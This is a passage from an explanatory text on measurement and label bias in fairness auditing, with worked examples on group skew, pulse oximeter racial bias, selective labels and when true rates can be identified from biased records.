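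Since nobody can observe θ, test designers usually compare people who have the same total score. This works if most of the questions are sound. But if every question is harder for group *b* by the same amount, members of group *b* are more able than members of group *a* with the same total. No single question then stands out, so the comparison doesn't reveal the bias. Test designers need evidence from outside the test to detect a bias that affects every question.

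### When a model writes the labels

A trained model can also be a measuring instrument. Tay and colleagues apply the idea of differential functioning to models that estimate personality from social media posts or video interviews. They define a model as having measurement bias if it gives different scores to members of different groups who have the same "ground truth", or if it is more accurate for one group than for another. The ground truth is usually a self-report questionnaire or a rating by observers, and Tay and colleagues warn that such data are fallible.

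Their test compares the model's score with Y instead of Y*, so it has the same weakness as an audit based on files. If observers rate confident women as less confident than equally confident men, a model that copies the ratings perfectly will pass.

The same difficulty arises when developers use a language model to label training data for another model. The language model's mistakes become part of P(Y | Y*, X, A). Suppose a language model has graded 10,000 essays as pass or fail, and experts regrade a sample. Among the essays the experts pass, the language model passes 90 out of 100 by native speakers and 75 out of 100 by other writers, a gap of 15 points between essays of the same quality, as far as the experts can tell. With only 100 essays in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the developers know that the error depends on group but not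 much about its size. If the experts are also too harsh on non-native writers, the essays they pass will include only those writers' strongest work, and the comparison may understate the problem. The result also applies only to one language model with one set of instructions, so a developer who changes either has a new observation model and needs to check it again.

### Group skew

Friedler and colleagues illustrate *structural bias* with research showing that verbal questions on the SAT function differently for African American test-takers. They define structural bias through *group skew*, the same quantity that their definition of non-discrimination limits. Group skew is how much the distances between groups change from the construct to the records, divided by how much the distances between people within each group change.

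In symbols, let G₁ to G_k be the k groups as they really are and G₁′ to G_k′ the same groups in the records. Then

σ = ρ_b / ρ_w

ρ_b = GW(groups, recorded groups) / (k(k − 1)/2)

ρ_w = (GW(G₁, G₁′) + … + GW(G_k, G_k′)) / k

In ρ_b, each group counts as a single point. GW, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, pairs the members of two collections so that the distances within one match those within the other as closely as possible, and it equals half the average mismatch that remains. A recording process has structural bias if σ is above a chosen threshold. Friedler and colleagues apply the same ratio to the step from records to decisions, where they call a high value "direct discrimination".

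Suppose two groups of equal size are 0.1 apart in true grit and 0.3 apart in survey scores, a difference of 0.2. Half of all randomly drawn pairs contain one member of each group, and the definition halves the result again, so ρ_b is 0.2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.05. If ρ_w is 0.01, the group skew is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5.

The skew is undefined for the simplest group-dependent error. If a survey understates grit by 0.3 for everyone in group *b*, distances within each group stay the same, so ρ_w, the ratio's denominator, is zero. Friedler and colleagues call this case unlikely and avoid it by moving every point a random distance of up to δ before the calculation. But when δ is small, halving it roughly doubles the skew, even though the survey has not changed.

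Group skew also ignores direction. If group *a* is really ten points ahead and the records put group *b* ten points ahead, the recorded distance between the groups equals the real one, so the skew is zero as long as there is some distortion within the groups. It also doesn't matter which record belongs to which person, because GW uses the best possible pairing. If a survey randomly shuffled the scores among group *b*'s members, ρ_w would not change. Extra noise within the groups can even lower the skew, since it increases the denominator.

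Measurement invariance fails in each of these examples, so it is the better of the two tests, but an auditor needs a trustworthy reference for the truth to calculate either.

### Errors in features: the pulse oximeter

A recorded feature may be a noisy version of one true characteristic, a mixture of several, or, in the worst case, unrelated to all of them. Friedler and colleagues mention years of experience as a record of how well an applicant knows a job, and age as a record of how much an offender avoids risk. Whether the errors are in features or outcomes also matters for fairness measures, since *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) shows that some criteria withstand certain errors that make others fail.

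Pulse oximeters are a good case to study because the true value can be measured. An oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light of two wavelengths through the tissue. It uses the amounts absorbed to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. A laboratory can measure the same quantity directly in blood from an artery. Here, X is the arterial measurement and X′ is the oximeter's reading.

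The best-known comparison by race used data from adults receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, and from intensive care patients at 178 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Researchers paired each oximeter reading with an arterial measurement taken within ten minutes of it, which gave about 48,000 pairs from about 10,000 patients. Among readings between 92% and 96%, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. Doctors call this *occult hypoxaemia*, a lack of oxygen that the oximeter misses.

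| Occult hypoxaemia among readings of 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed them, to 11.4% and 3.6%.

These percentages help a doctor judge how far to trust a reading. They do not directly test measurement invariance, because they are calculated among patients with the same reading, whereas invariance concerns patients with the same true oxygen level. Suppose an oximeter has the same error rates in two groups of 1,000 patients, showing a normal reading for 20% of the patients with low oxygen and 90% of the others. If 100 people in group *a* have low oxygen, 20 of the group's 830 normal readings are false, or 2.4%. If 300 people in group *b* have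 low oxygen, 60 of its 690 normal readings are false, or 8.7%. The second figure is more than three times the first, although the device's error rates are the same in both groups.

Adriaensen and colleagues also describe feature errors by the probability of the true feature given the recorded one. This description suits a classifier that has only the recorded feature, but it mixes the construct model with the observation model.

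Another Michigan result is less open to this objection. Researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen measurement with a true saturation below 88% has a lower reading than a randomly chosen measurement above that level. This chance was 84% for Black patients and 89% for white patients. How common low oxygen is in each group does not affect this number, although the number still depends on how far below or above 88% the patients' true saturations were.

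Later research found similar gaps in other patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that oximeters overstated saturation by an average of 4.3 points in Black children and 3.5 points in white children, with the same scatter in both groups. Occult hypoxaemia occurred in 9.6% of measurements from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. Among patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found both a larger average error and more scatter in Black patients. A normal reading was therefore less reliable for a Black patient than for a white patient, even if an earlier reading had closely matched the blood test. Subtracting a fixed number of points from Black patients' readings would not reduce the scatter.

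Race is only a proxy for the colour of the skin that the light has to cross. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, therefore measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records the colour of reflected light. They studied 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units, and tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. Staff put the oximeters on a patient's fingers just before taking a routine blood sample, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements.

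All five devices overstated low saturations and understated high ones, to some degree in patients of every skin tone. Readings were also 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin, depending on the device. Martin and colleagues adjusted for the true saturation, so this difference is direct evidence against measurement invariance.

A difference of about one point can matter because the health service had told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues found that when true saturation was 92% or less, devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device. False alarms were rarer for dark skin, as expected when readings are too high.

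A small shift can have such a large effect because many readings lie close to the cut-off. Suppose that readings for people with a true saturation of 92% average 93% and have a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of these people get a reading above 94%. If the readings are 1.5 points higher, 60% do. The differences that Martin and colleagues found may not be exactly the same size in people at home, who are less ill than patients on ventilators, but nothing in the design suggests that they would disappear.

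The evidence that the errors harm patients is weaker than the evidence that they occur. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is likely more common in Black patients. It also finds that patients with the condition fare worse than those without it. However, it considers the studies too few and too different to establish how much the errors add to disparities in treatment and health.

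Regulators have moved slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. In January 2025 the agency published stricter draft advice in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends at least 150 participants spread over three groups of skin tone, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers would assess skin tone both by eye, with a ten-shade chart, and with an instrument. They could label a device as performing comparably across skin tones if it did so. The draft does not cover oximeters sold as general wellness products, which the FDA does not review before they go on sale.

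The advice is non-binding and was still a draft in autumn 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeters only as "under construction". The agency has now made the final version a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### People who never enter the data

Every error discussed so far concerns people who have a record. P(S = 1 | Y*, X, A) is the probability that a person has one, given Y*, X and A. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with too few pictures from many parts of the world. A model can learn little about places missing from its training data, even if every label is correct.

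The effect of selection on a group's recorded rate depends on what determines who has a file. Take a group of 1,000 people, 300 of whom are ill. If a random half of the group has files, about 150 of the 500 files belong to ill people, and the rate is still about 30%. The estimate is less precise and a classifier has fewer examples to learn from, but the rate has no systematic error. If illness itself halves the chance of having a file, the recorded rate falls to about 18%, as in the diabetes example. If selection depends only on a feature such as distance from a hospital, the recorded rate among people at each distance is correct. An analyst can then recover the group's overall rate by giving more weight to the files of people who live far away, provided that some of those people have files and the analyst knows how many of them are in the population.

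Researchers sometimes select by group on purpose. Martin and colleagues recruited more patients with dark skin than a random sample would have included, to estimate the oximeters' errors for those patients more precisely. The oversampling did not bias their comparison, because they compared readings with blood samples at each skin tone, but it would have biased a naive estimate of the average error across all English patients.

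### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A bank keeps a file on every applicant, but it learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the problem of *selective labels*. Let D be 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and let Y* be whether the person would repay if given a loan. For each group,

P(Y* = 1 | A) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, A) × P(D = 1 | A) + P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, A) × P(D = 0 | A)

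The bank knows everything on the right-hand side except P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, A), the repayment rate that rejected applicants would have had.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups and approves 800 from group *a* and 500 from group *b*. In both groups, 90% of the borrowers repay. This doesn't establish that the groups are equally reliable, because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In group *a*, 720 people repaid and 200 are unknown, so the true rate for all applicants could be anything from 72% to 92%. In group *b*, where the bank rejected more applicants, 450 repaid and 500 are unknown, so the range is wider, from 45% to 95%.

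Equal repayment rates among borrowers do not show that the bank used the same standard for both groups, since the rate depends on everyone it approved, not just those who barely qualified. The bank could estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid like approved applicants with the same recorded features. That assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they noticed in an interview but did not record.

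The oximeter comparisons have a version of this problem. In ordinary care, a doctor who sees a reassuring reading has less reason to order a blood test, so some of the most misleading readings may never be checked against an arterial measurement. Martin and colleagues reduced this risk by using routine blood samples and keeping the test devices' readings out of clinical decisions, although staff still relied on another oximeter at the bedside. A bank can address the problem more directly by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. It then learns their repayment rate but loses money on the loans that default.

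## What recording errors do to group rates and fairness measures

An analyst who knows how often a recording process fails can calculate the rate that the files will show. Suppose everyone has a file, and let m_A be group A's miss rate, P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A), and f_A its false record rate, P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, A). The recorded cases are the true cases that somebody caught plus the people without the outcome whom somebody entered by mistake:

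P(Y = 1 | A) = (1 − m_A) × P(Y* = 1 | A) + f_A × P(Y* = 0 | A)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and applies it to a rapid HIV test. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. Other research suggested that the test detects 94% of infections and gives a false positive for 3% of uninfected people, which would put the true rate at only 2.4%. On these figures, more than half of the positive results are false. The estimate is rough, because the false positive rate comes from just 32 uninfected people, but it illustrates why false records matter so much when an outcome is rare, since almost everyone lacks the outcome and could be falsely recorded as having it.

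If both groups have the same miss rate m and false record rate f, the recorded gap between them is (1 − m − f) times the true gap, so these errors can shrink the gap but cannot create one. For example, with a miss rate of 10% and a false record rate of 5%, a true gap of 10 points is recorded as 8.5 points.

Errors that differ by group can have much larger effects. In the table below, doctors record 90% of the cases in group *a* and 60% of those in group *b*, and they make no false records. Group *a* has a true rate of 30%, so its recorded rate is 27%.

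| True rate in group *b* | Recorded rate in group *b* | True gap | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | None | *a* higher by 9 points |
| 40% | 24% | *b* higher by 10 points | *a* higher by 3 points |
| 45% | 27% | *b* higher by 15 points | None |

### One classifier, judged by two sets of outcomes

Fairness measures also depend on whether the classifier flagged the people whose records are wrong. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and 300 true cases of diabetes, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both. Doctors again record 90% of cases in group *a* and 60% in group *b*, and they miss cases at random.

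| | True outcomes, either group | Recorded outcomes, group *a* | Recorded outcomes, group *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| Cases flagged | 240 | 216 | 144 |
| Non-cases | 700 | 730 | 820 |
| Non-cases flagged | 70 | 94 | 166 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 77.4% | 69.7% | 46.5% |
| Rate of positive decisions | 31% | 31% | 31% |

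The classifier works equally well for both groups, but an auditor who has only the files would conclude that false alarms are far more common in group *b* and that a flag is less likely to be correct there.

The true positive rate does not change because the recorded cases are a random sample of the true ones, and the classifier flags 80% of any such sample. In group *b*, the recorded non-cases include 120 ill people. The classifier correctly flags 96 of them, but each of those flags counts as a false alarm. The positive predictive value falls because the classifier still flags 310 people, but fewer of them are recorded as ill. The new value is the original multiplied by the share of cases recorded, which in group *b* is 0.60 × 77.4% = 46.5%.

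Recording errors distort measured calibration in the same way. Among people in group *b* with a correct risk score of 50%, only 30% have a diagnosis, so the score appears to exaggerate their risk.

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) finds this pattern in data made up of confirmed positives and unlabelled examples. Such data are common in molecular biology, where an experiment can confirm that a protein has some function but a failed experiment does not rule that function out. If the confirmed positives are a random sample of all positives, researchers can estimate the true positive rate directly. To estimate the false positive rate, they also need to know what share of the unlabelled examples are positive.

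False records have the opposite effect. Suppose doctors find every true case in group *b* but also diagnose 10% of the healthy people at random. The files then contain 370 cases, and the classifier flags 247 of them, so the recorded true positive rate drops to 67%. The false positive rate stays at 10%, because the people still recorded as healthy are a random sample of all healthy people in the group.

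Even errors that satisfy measurement invariance can create a gap in a fairness measure if base rates differ. If group *b* has 200 true cases instead of 300 and doctors miss 10% of cases in both groups, the recorded false positive rate is 12.9% in group *a* and 11.7% in group *b*. Group *a* has more ill people, so more of them are wrongly recorded as non-cases.

In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested equal errors by keeping each model fixed and flipping up to 30% of the test labels at random. Across six tasks, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. They attribute this to group size, but a small group size alone mainly makes the result less predictable. Differences in base rates or a small initial calibration error, which makes the same absolute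 change a larger percentage, could also contribute.

### When the missed cases are not random

Doctors' mistakes can distort the recorded true positive rate if they are related to the classifier's flags. Suppose group *b* has 300 ill people, of whom the classifier flags 240, so the true rate is 80%. Doctors miss 120 of the 300. If the classifier flagged all 120 missed cases, the files contain 180 cases, 120 of them flagged, and the recorded rate is 66.7%. At the other extreme, doctors miss all 60 ill people whom the classifier did not flag, plus 60 whom it did. Every recorded case then has a flag, and the recorded rate is 100%. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that a true gap in error rates can even have the opposite sign from the recorded one.

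An inflated rate is the more likely result when a classifier has learned from the same doctors' diagnoses. If doctors overlook diabetes in young people, the classifier learns that young people rarely have it, and both miss the same patients. Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect old one. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) compare a hypothetical new typhoid test, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, against blood culture, which misses about half of infections. If a fifth of patients are infected and the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test's measured true positive rate is still 80%, but its measured false positive rate is 18%. If both tests tend to miss the same patients, the new one will seem to detect more than 80% of infections.

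In the extreme case, a classifier reproduces the doctors' diagnoses exactly, flagging 270 people in group *a* and 180 in group *b*. It makes no errors when compared with the recorded diagnoses, so it meets equalised odds perfectly, yet it finds 90% of the people who are actually ill in group *a* and only 60% in group *b*. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raise this objection to a study of medical classifiers. Its researchers had split each dataset at random into training and test data, so both parts contained the same bias, and an unfair model might show no disparity.

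Auditors can look for such errors without a clean set of labels, though with less certainty. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study models that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions. They compare each human outline with the confident predictions of a model trained on other images to check whether one group's outlines tend to be too wide or too narrow. They warn that the disagreements may come from the model's own errors. The method could also miss a bias that the model has learned to reproduce.

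### Which criteria hold when a firm learns from faulty data

A firm that chooses its decision rule from faulty data needs to know whether a rule that looks fair in those data is fair in truth. Liao and Naghizadeh analyse this for an advantaged group *a* and a disadvantaged group *b*, under these assumptions:

- Each person has a single score, and people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified.
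- The firm accepts everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups. It picks the most profitable cut-offs that meet one fairness criterion exactly.
- The errors affect only the data from which the firm learns. It later applies its cut-offs to correct scores.

They then check whether the criterion holds for people's true qualifications.

| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
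|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of *b* recorded as unqualified, at random | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of *a* recorded as qualified, at random | Holds | Fails in general | Holds |
| Scores of qualified members of *b* recorded too low | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Equalised odds requires both error rates to be equal, so in general it fails in all three cases. The results for labels have the same explanation as those in the diabetes table. If the firm's predecessor overlooked qualified members of group *b* at random, meaning with the same probability at every score, the rest still have scores typical of qualified people, and the firm calculates the true positive rate correctly at every cut-off. If interviewers mostly overlooked qualified people with low scores, this result would no longer apply.

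The fairness criterion is less robust to errors in scores. Suppose qualified members of group *b* average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, but the data put their average at 65. A firm with a cut-off of 60 would expect to accept 69% of these members, and would accept 84% if it later used correct scores. But an oximeter that reads too high for patients with dark skin will usually do so both in the training data and at the bedside. If the outcomes are correct and later decisions use the same faulty readings, the rates calculated from the data are the true ones and the criterion holds, although the decisions may be less accurate for one group.

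Recording errors can also do harm when the firm meets a fairness criterion. When the data understate group *b*'s qualifications, the cut-offs rise for both groups, even under demographic parity or equal true positive rates, so the firm rejects more of the qualified people in each group.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the results on three public datasets by adding errors, learning a rule from the altered data and applying it to the original data. In the FICO credit score data, they lowered the recorded repayment probabilities of Black borrowers. Demographic parity and equal true positive rates still held, but the gap in false positive rates grew from under 1 point to about 4. In Adult, a dataset on American incomes, they recorded some low-earning men as high earners. Based on straight lines fitted to the results, the gap in true positive rates rose about 20 times as steeply as the gap in false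 positive rates.

The German credit data were an exception. When Liao and Naghizadeh recorded some older people with bad credit as having good credit, the true positive rates stayed close together, although the theory allows them to diverge. Few older people in the data had bad credit, and the true positive rates were already near their maximum. A simulation with 100,000 people confirmed the result for scores. These experiments show that the arithmetic carries over to classifiers with many features. They are not evidence that real records contain random errors, since Liao and Naghizadeh added the errors themselves and treated the original data as correct.

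Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, reach a similar ranking by calculating how far each measure could be from its true value under several kinds of bias. Across 14 benchmark datasets, demographic parity was the most robust criterion, and equal positive predictive values were among the most fragile. They judge that every dataset has at least one of the biases they study, and that 69% use a poor proxy for the outcome.

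Demographic parity is robust to errors in outcomes because it does not use outcomes. An auditor can calculate it even when most outcomes are missing, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. But for the same reason, it cannot be used to tell whether a classifier is flagging the wrong people.

### Gaps in performance without any recording error

A gap in a fairness measure is also weak evidence of a recording error. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, added known biases to data on whether Americans would sign up for a public service. In the original data, which they treated as the truth, 12% of Black people and 54% of white people were likely to sign up. All six fairness measures indicated substantial bias before the researchers had added any, and most barely changed when the researchers added label bias.

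Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model's performance will usually differ between groups because the groups contain different mixes of people. This happens even when the data represent the population, the outcomes are correct and the model makes the best possible predictions.

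Suppose a clinic can distinguish only two types of patient, high-risk and low-risk. In every group, 60% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have diabetes. The classifier flags every high-risk patient.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 400 | 200 |
| Low-risk patients | 600 | 800 |
| True cases | 240 + 60 = 300 | 120 + 80 = 200 |
| True positive rate | 240 of 300 = 80% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
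| False positive rate | 160 of 700 = 23% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 240 of 400 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |

The classifier treats identical patients the same way, and its estimate of each type's risk is correct. Its true positive rate is still 20 points lower in group *b*, because more of that group's cases occur among people who appear low-risk. More data of the same kind would not change this. The gap may still matter to the 80 ill people in group *b* whom the classifier does not flag, and a better blood test might find them.

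To evaluate a classifier on group *b*, Pfohl and colleagues propose that auditors weight each person in the whole population so that the weighted population has group *b*'s mix of patients. Auditors then compare the classifier's performance in the weighted population with its performance in group *b*. In the clinic example, this weighting removes the difference in performance.

Which variable auditors should match on depends on how the groups differ. Matching on features works if people with the same features have the same risk in every group. If the groups differ only in how common the illness is, so that ill people have the same range of features in every group, auditors should match on the outcome, provided the classifier does not use group membership. In other cases, only the risk score is suitable, and only if it is the best possible score for each group.

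Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can predict badly and still pass this comparison. If the clinic's classifier flagged patients by coin toss, for example, matching on features would show no difference between the groups.

They tried the method on census data from California. When they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, features such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted who had public health insurance, the features explained less, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features therefore had different rates of coverage in different groups. This could reflect real circumstances that the census does not record, or errors in what it does record. The method cannot separate the two because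 it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

### What selection does to the comparison

Selection can also make the people in the data differ from the people on whom the classifier will be used. Pfohl and colleagues consider classifiers that use both features and group membership, and work out when the best such classifier for the selected data also gives correct risks for the whole population.

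| What determines who has a file | Risk estimates for the whole population |
|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Correct |
| The outcome alone | Wrong, but equally so for people with the same true risk in different groups |
| The outcome together with features, group or both | Wrong in general, possibly by different amounts in different groups |

One of their simulations illustrates the last row. In both groups, 80% of people without the outcome enter the data. Of people with the outcome, 50% enter in one group and 25% in the other. Among people with a true risk of 30%, the risk in the data is then 21% in the first group and 12% in the second. Both figures are correct for the data, so a test on held-out data would show that the classifier is well calibrated. The error appears only when somebody applies the classifier to the whole population.

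Performance measures can change even when the risk estimates stay correct. Suppose every low-risk patient in group *a* of the clinic example has a file, but only half of the high-risk patients do. The files then contain 120 high-risk and 60 low-risk cases, and the measured true positive rate is 67% instead of 80%. If everyone in group *b* has a file, the measured gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 7, although neither the patients nor the classifier has changed. An auditor who knows how many high-risk patients have no file can recover the 80% by counting each high-risk file twice.

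## When the true rates can be worked out from the records

The auditor who counts each high-risk file twice has to learn from outside the files how many high-risk patients have no file. Correcting wrong entries also takes outside information because, even if everyone has a file, each group's single recorded rate depends on three unknown numbers: the true rate, the miss rate and the false record rate. The 18% in group *b*'s diabetes files could come from the true rates of 30% or 20% considered earlier, but it could also come from a true rate of 10%, if doctors miss nobody and wrongly diagnose about 9% of healthy people.

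A larger sample makes the 18% more precise but adds no equation. Dividing the patients into five age bands adds an equation for each band's recorded rate, but also an unknown for each band's true rate. If doctors make errors at the same rates in every band, each group has five equations and seven unknowns. If the error rates vary with age, each group has fifteen unknowns.

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it at a single value. The records alone do not identify the true rates, so whether the rates can be worked out depends on which assumptions we add.

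### A fair world behind the data

Favier and colleagues begin with an assumption about the truth, their "fair world", and ask whether a biased process could have turned such a world into a given dataset.

For label bias that depends only on the true outcome and the group, their straight-line relation between true and recorded probabilities is, with miss rate m_A and false record rate f_A:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A) = f_A + (1 − m_A − f_A) × P(Y* = 1 | X = x, A)

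Every recorded probability in a group therefore lies between f_A and 1 − m_A, provided that a true yes is more likely than a true no to become a recorded yes. This limits how large the errors can be. Let r be the group's overall recorded rate, and let L and H be the lowest and highest recorded rates among people with the same features. The false record rate can be at most L, and the share of true cases recorded must be at least H. The true rate is lowest if there are no misses and the false record rate equals L. It is highest if there are no false records and the share recorded equals H:

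(r − L) / (1 − L) ≤ P(Y* = 1 | A) ≤ r / H

If the two groups have equal true rates, their ranges must overlap. Favier and colleagues apply this test to two toy datasets that give each person's sex, degree and a positive or negative label. A man's degree sometimes determines his label in the dataset called "clear-cut" here, but never in the "mixed" one.

| Share with a positive label | Clear-cut: men | Clear-cut: women | Mixed: men | Mixed: women |
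|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Everyone | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Possible true rate | 5/7 | 10/37 to 15/37 | 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 2/3 |

In the clear-cut dataset, no man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one. The men's labels therefore cannot contain errors, and their true rate must be 5/7, or 71%. The women's true rate cannot exceed 15/37, or 41%, even if a third of the women who should have a positive label lost it. Label bias of this kind therefore could not have produced this dataset if the true rates were equal. The mixed dataset is compatible with equal true rates, because the possible rates for men and for women both include every rate from 1/3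 to 2/3.

Passing the test leaves many possible error rates. Two accounts that fit the mixed dataset exactly put the blame in different places:

| | Records flatter men | Records overlook women |
|---|---|---|
| True rate in both groups | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Miss rate, men and women | 0, 0 | 1/6, 1/3 |
| False record rate, men and women | 1/3, 1/6 | 0, 0 |

The choice between the two accounts can change who gets hired. Suppose an employer wants to hire everyone whose chance of a true positive is at least 45%. On both accounts, that includes the men with master's degrees and doctorates. But women with bachelor's or master's degrees have a 20% chance if the records overstate men's rates and a 50% chance if they understate women's, so they would be hired only in the second case. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the scores amounts to choosing a different cut-off for each group, and that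 nobody can tell which cut-offs are right without further information.

A failed test is also not conclusive. The test requires exact knowledge of the recorded probabilities, but in a small dataset three men with the same features may all have positive labels by chance, which puts H at 100% and makes the range too narrow. The test also assumes that the records are better than chance in each group. If somebody had reversed every man's label in the clear-cut dataset, the men's true rate would be 2/7, or 29%, which lies inside the women's range.

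### The same chances for people with the same features

In the other fair world, Y* is independent of A given X, so men and women with the same degree have the same chance of a positive true label. Favier and colleagues call this "We're All Equal", but it differs from Friedler and colleagues' axiom of the same name.

Under label bias, this world can also be tested against the records. If each group's recorded rates are a straight-line function of the same true rates, the women's recorded rates must be a straight-line function of the men's. The clear-cut dataset now passes, because the women's recorded rate is two thirds of the men's for every degree. The mixed dataset now fails, because men and women have equal recorded rates with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate but not with a master's.

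The clear-cut dataset has a unique solution. The men's labels contain no errors, so a third of the women who should have a positive label have a negative one instead, and the women's true rate is 41%. A gap of about 30 points remains because fewer of the women have advanced degrees. That gap is fair only by assumption, because this fair world is defined with degrees as a legitimate basis for the label.

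In most datasets, the true rates cannot be worked out from the records alone. Suppose men's recorded rates are 30% and 60% for two levels of education, and women's are 20% and 40%. The men's records may be correct and the women's may miss a third of true cases. Alternatively, the true rates may be 50% and 100% for both sexes, with 40% of cases missing from the men's records and 60% from the women's. Adding more levels of education would not identify the true rates, even if it produced more equations than unknowns, because an analyst can always shift or stretch the whole set of true rates, within limits, and adjust the error rates to compensate. Two numbers remain free, so two more restrictions are needed.

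### When selection is the problem

Favier and colleagues repeat the exercise for data in which the chance of having a record depends on the true outcome and the group. The records then have to meet different conditions:

| Assumption about the truth | Errors in the recorded outcome | Selection into the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates in both groups | The two ranges of possible rates overlap | None: any recorded rates can fit |
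| Equal chances for people with the same features | One group's recorded rates are a straight-line function of the other's | One group's recorded odds are a constant multiple of the other's |

An analyst who believes in equal rates and blames selection can therefore never be refuted by the records.

Selection also causes problems for an analyst who manages to find the right model. Suppose each group has 400 high-risk patients, 60% of whom are ill, and 600 low-risk patients, 10% of whom are ill, so the true rate of illness is 30% in both groups. Everyone in group *a* has a file. In group *b*, every healthy patient has a file but only half of the ill patients at each risk level do, so the files cover 280 high-risk and 570 low-risk patients.

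A model that assigns the correct risks of 60% and 10% predicts an average of 30% across group *a*'s files and 26.5% across group *b*'s. This is a demographic parity gap of 3.5 points, even though the groups are equal and the model is correct. An analyst who forces the gap to zero makes the model worse. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection removes positive cases from only one group, the gap persists however much data there is, unless the features carry no information about the outcome in that group.

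They use the result to explain a simulation by Wick and colleagues, in which several methods for reducing the gap did badly under selection bias. The method that still worked measured the gap on a representative sample. This sample only had to include people's features and groups, not their outcomes, so it may be much cheaper to obtain than a sample with correct labels.

### The decision a person deserves

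*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) adds the restrictions that are missing for label bias. The recorded outcome Y is a past decision, such as whether a bank approved a loan. The true outcome Y* is the *desert decision*, the one a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. The term comes from philosophical writing on what people deserve. In the paper's loan example, an applicant deserves approval if a score based on income, debts and late payments is above a threshold.

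Let *a* be the advantaged group and *b* the disadvantaged one. Zhang and colleagues split the features into X and a yes-or-no variable Z, and make three assumptions:

- **Equal desert:** Among people with the same X and Z, the deserved decision does not depend on the group.
- **One-sided errors:** Nobody in group *b* receives a yes without deserving it, and nobody in group *a* who deserves a yes receives a no. Errors in the opposite directions may occur, but not with certainty.
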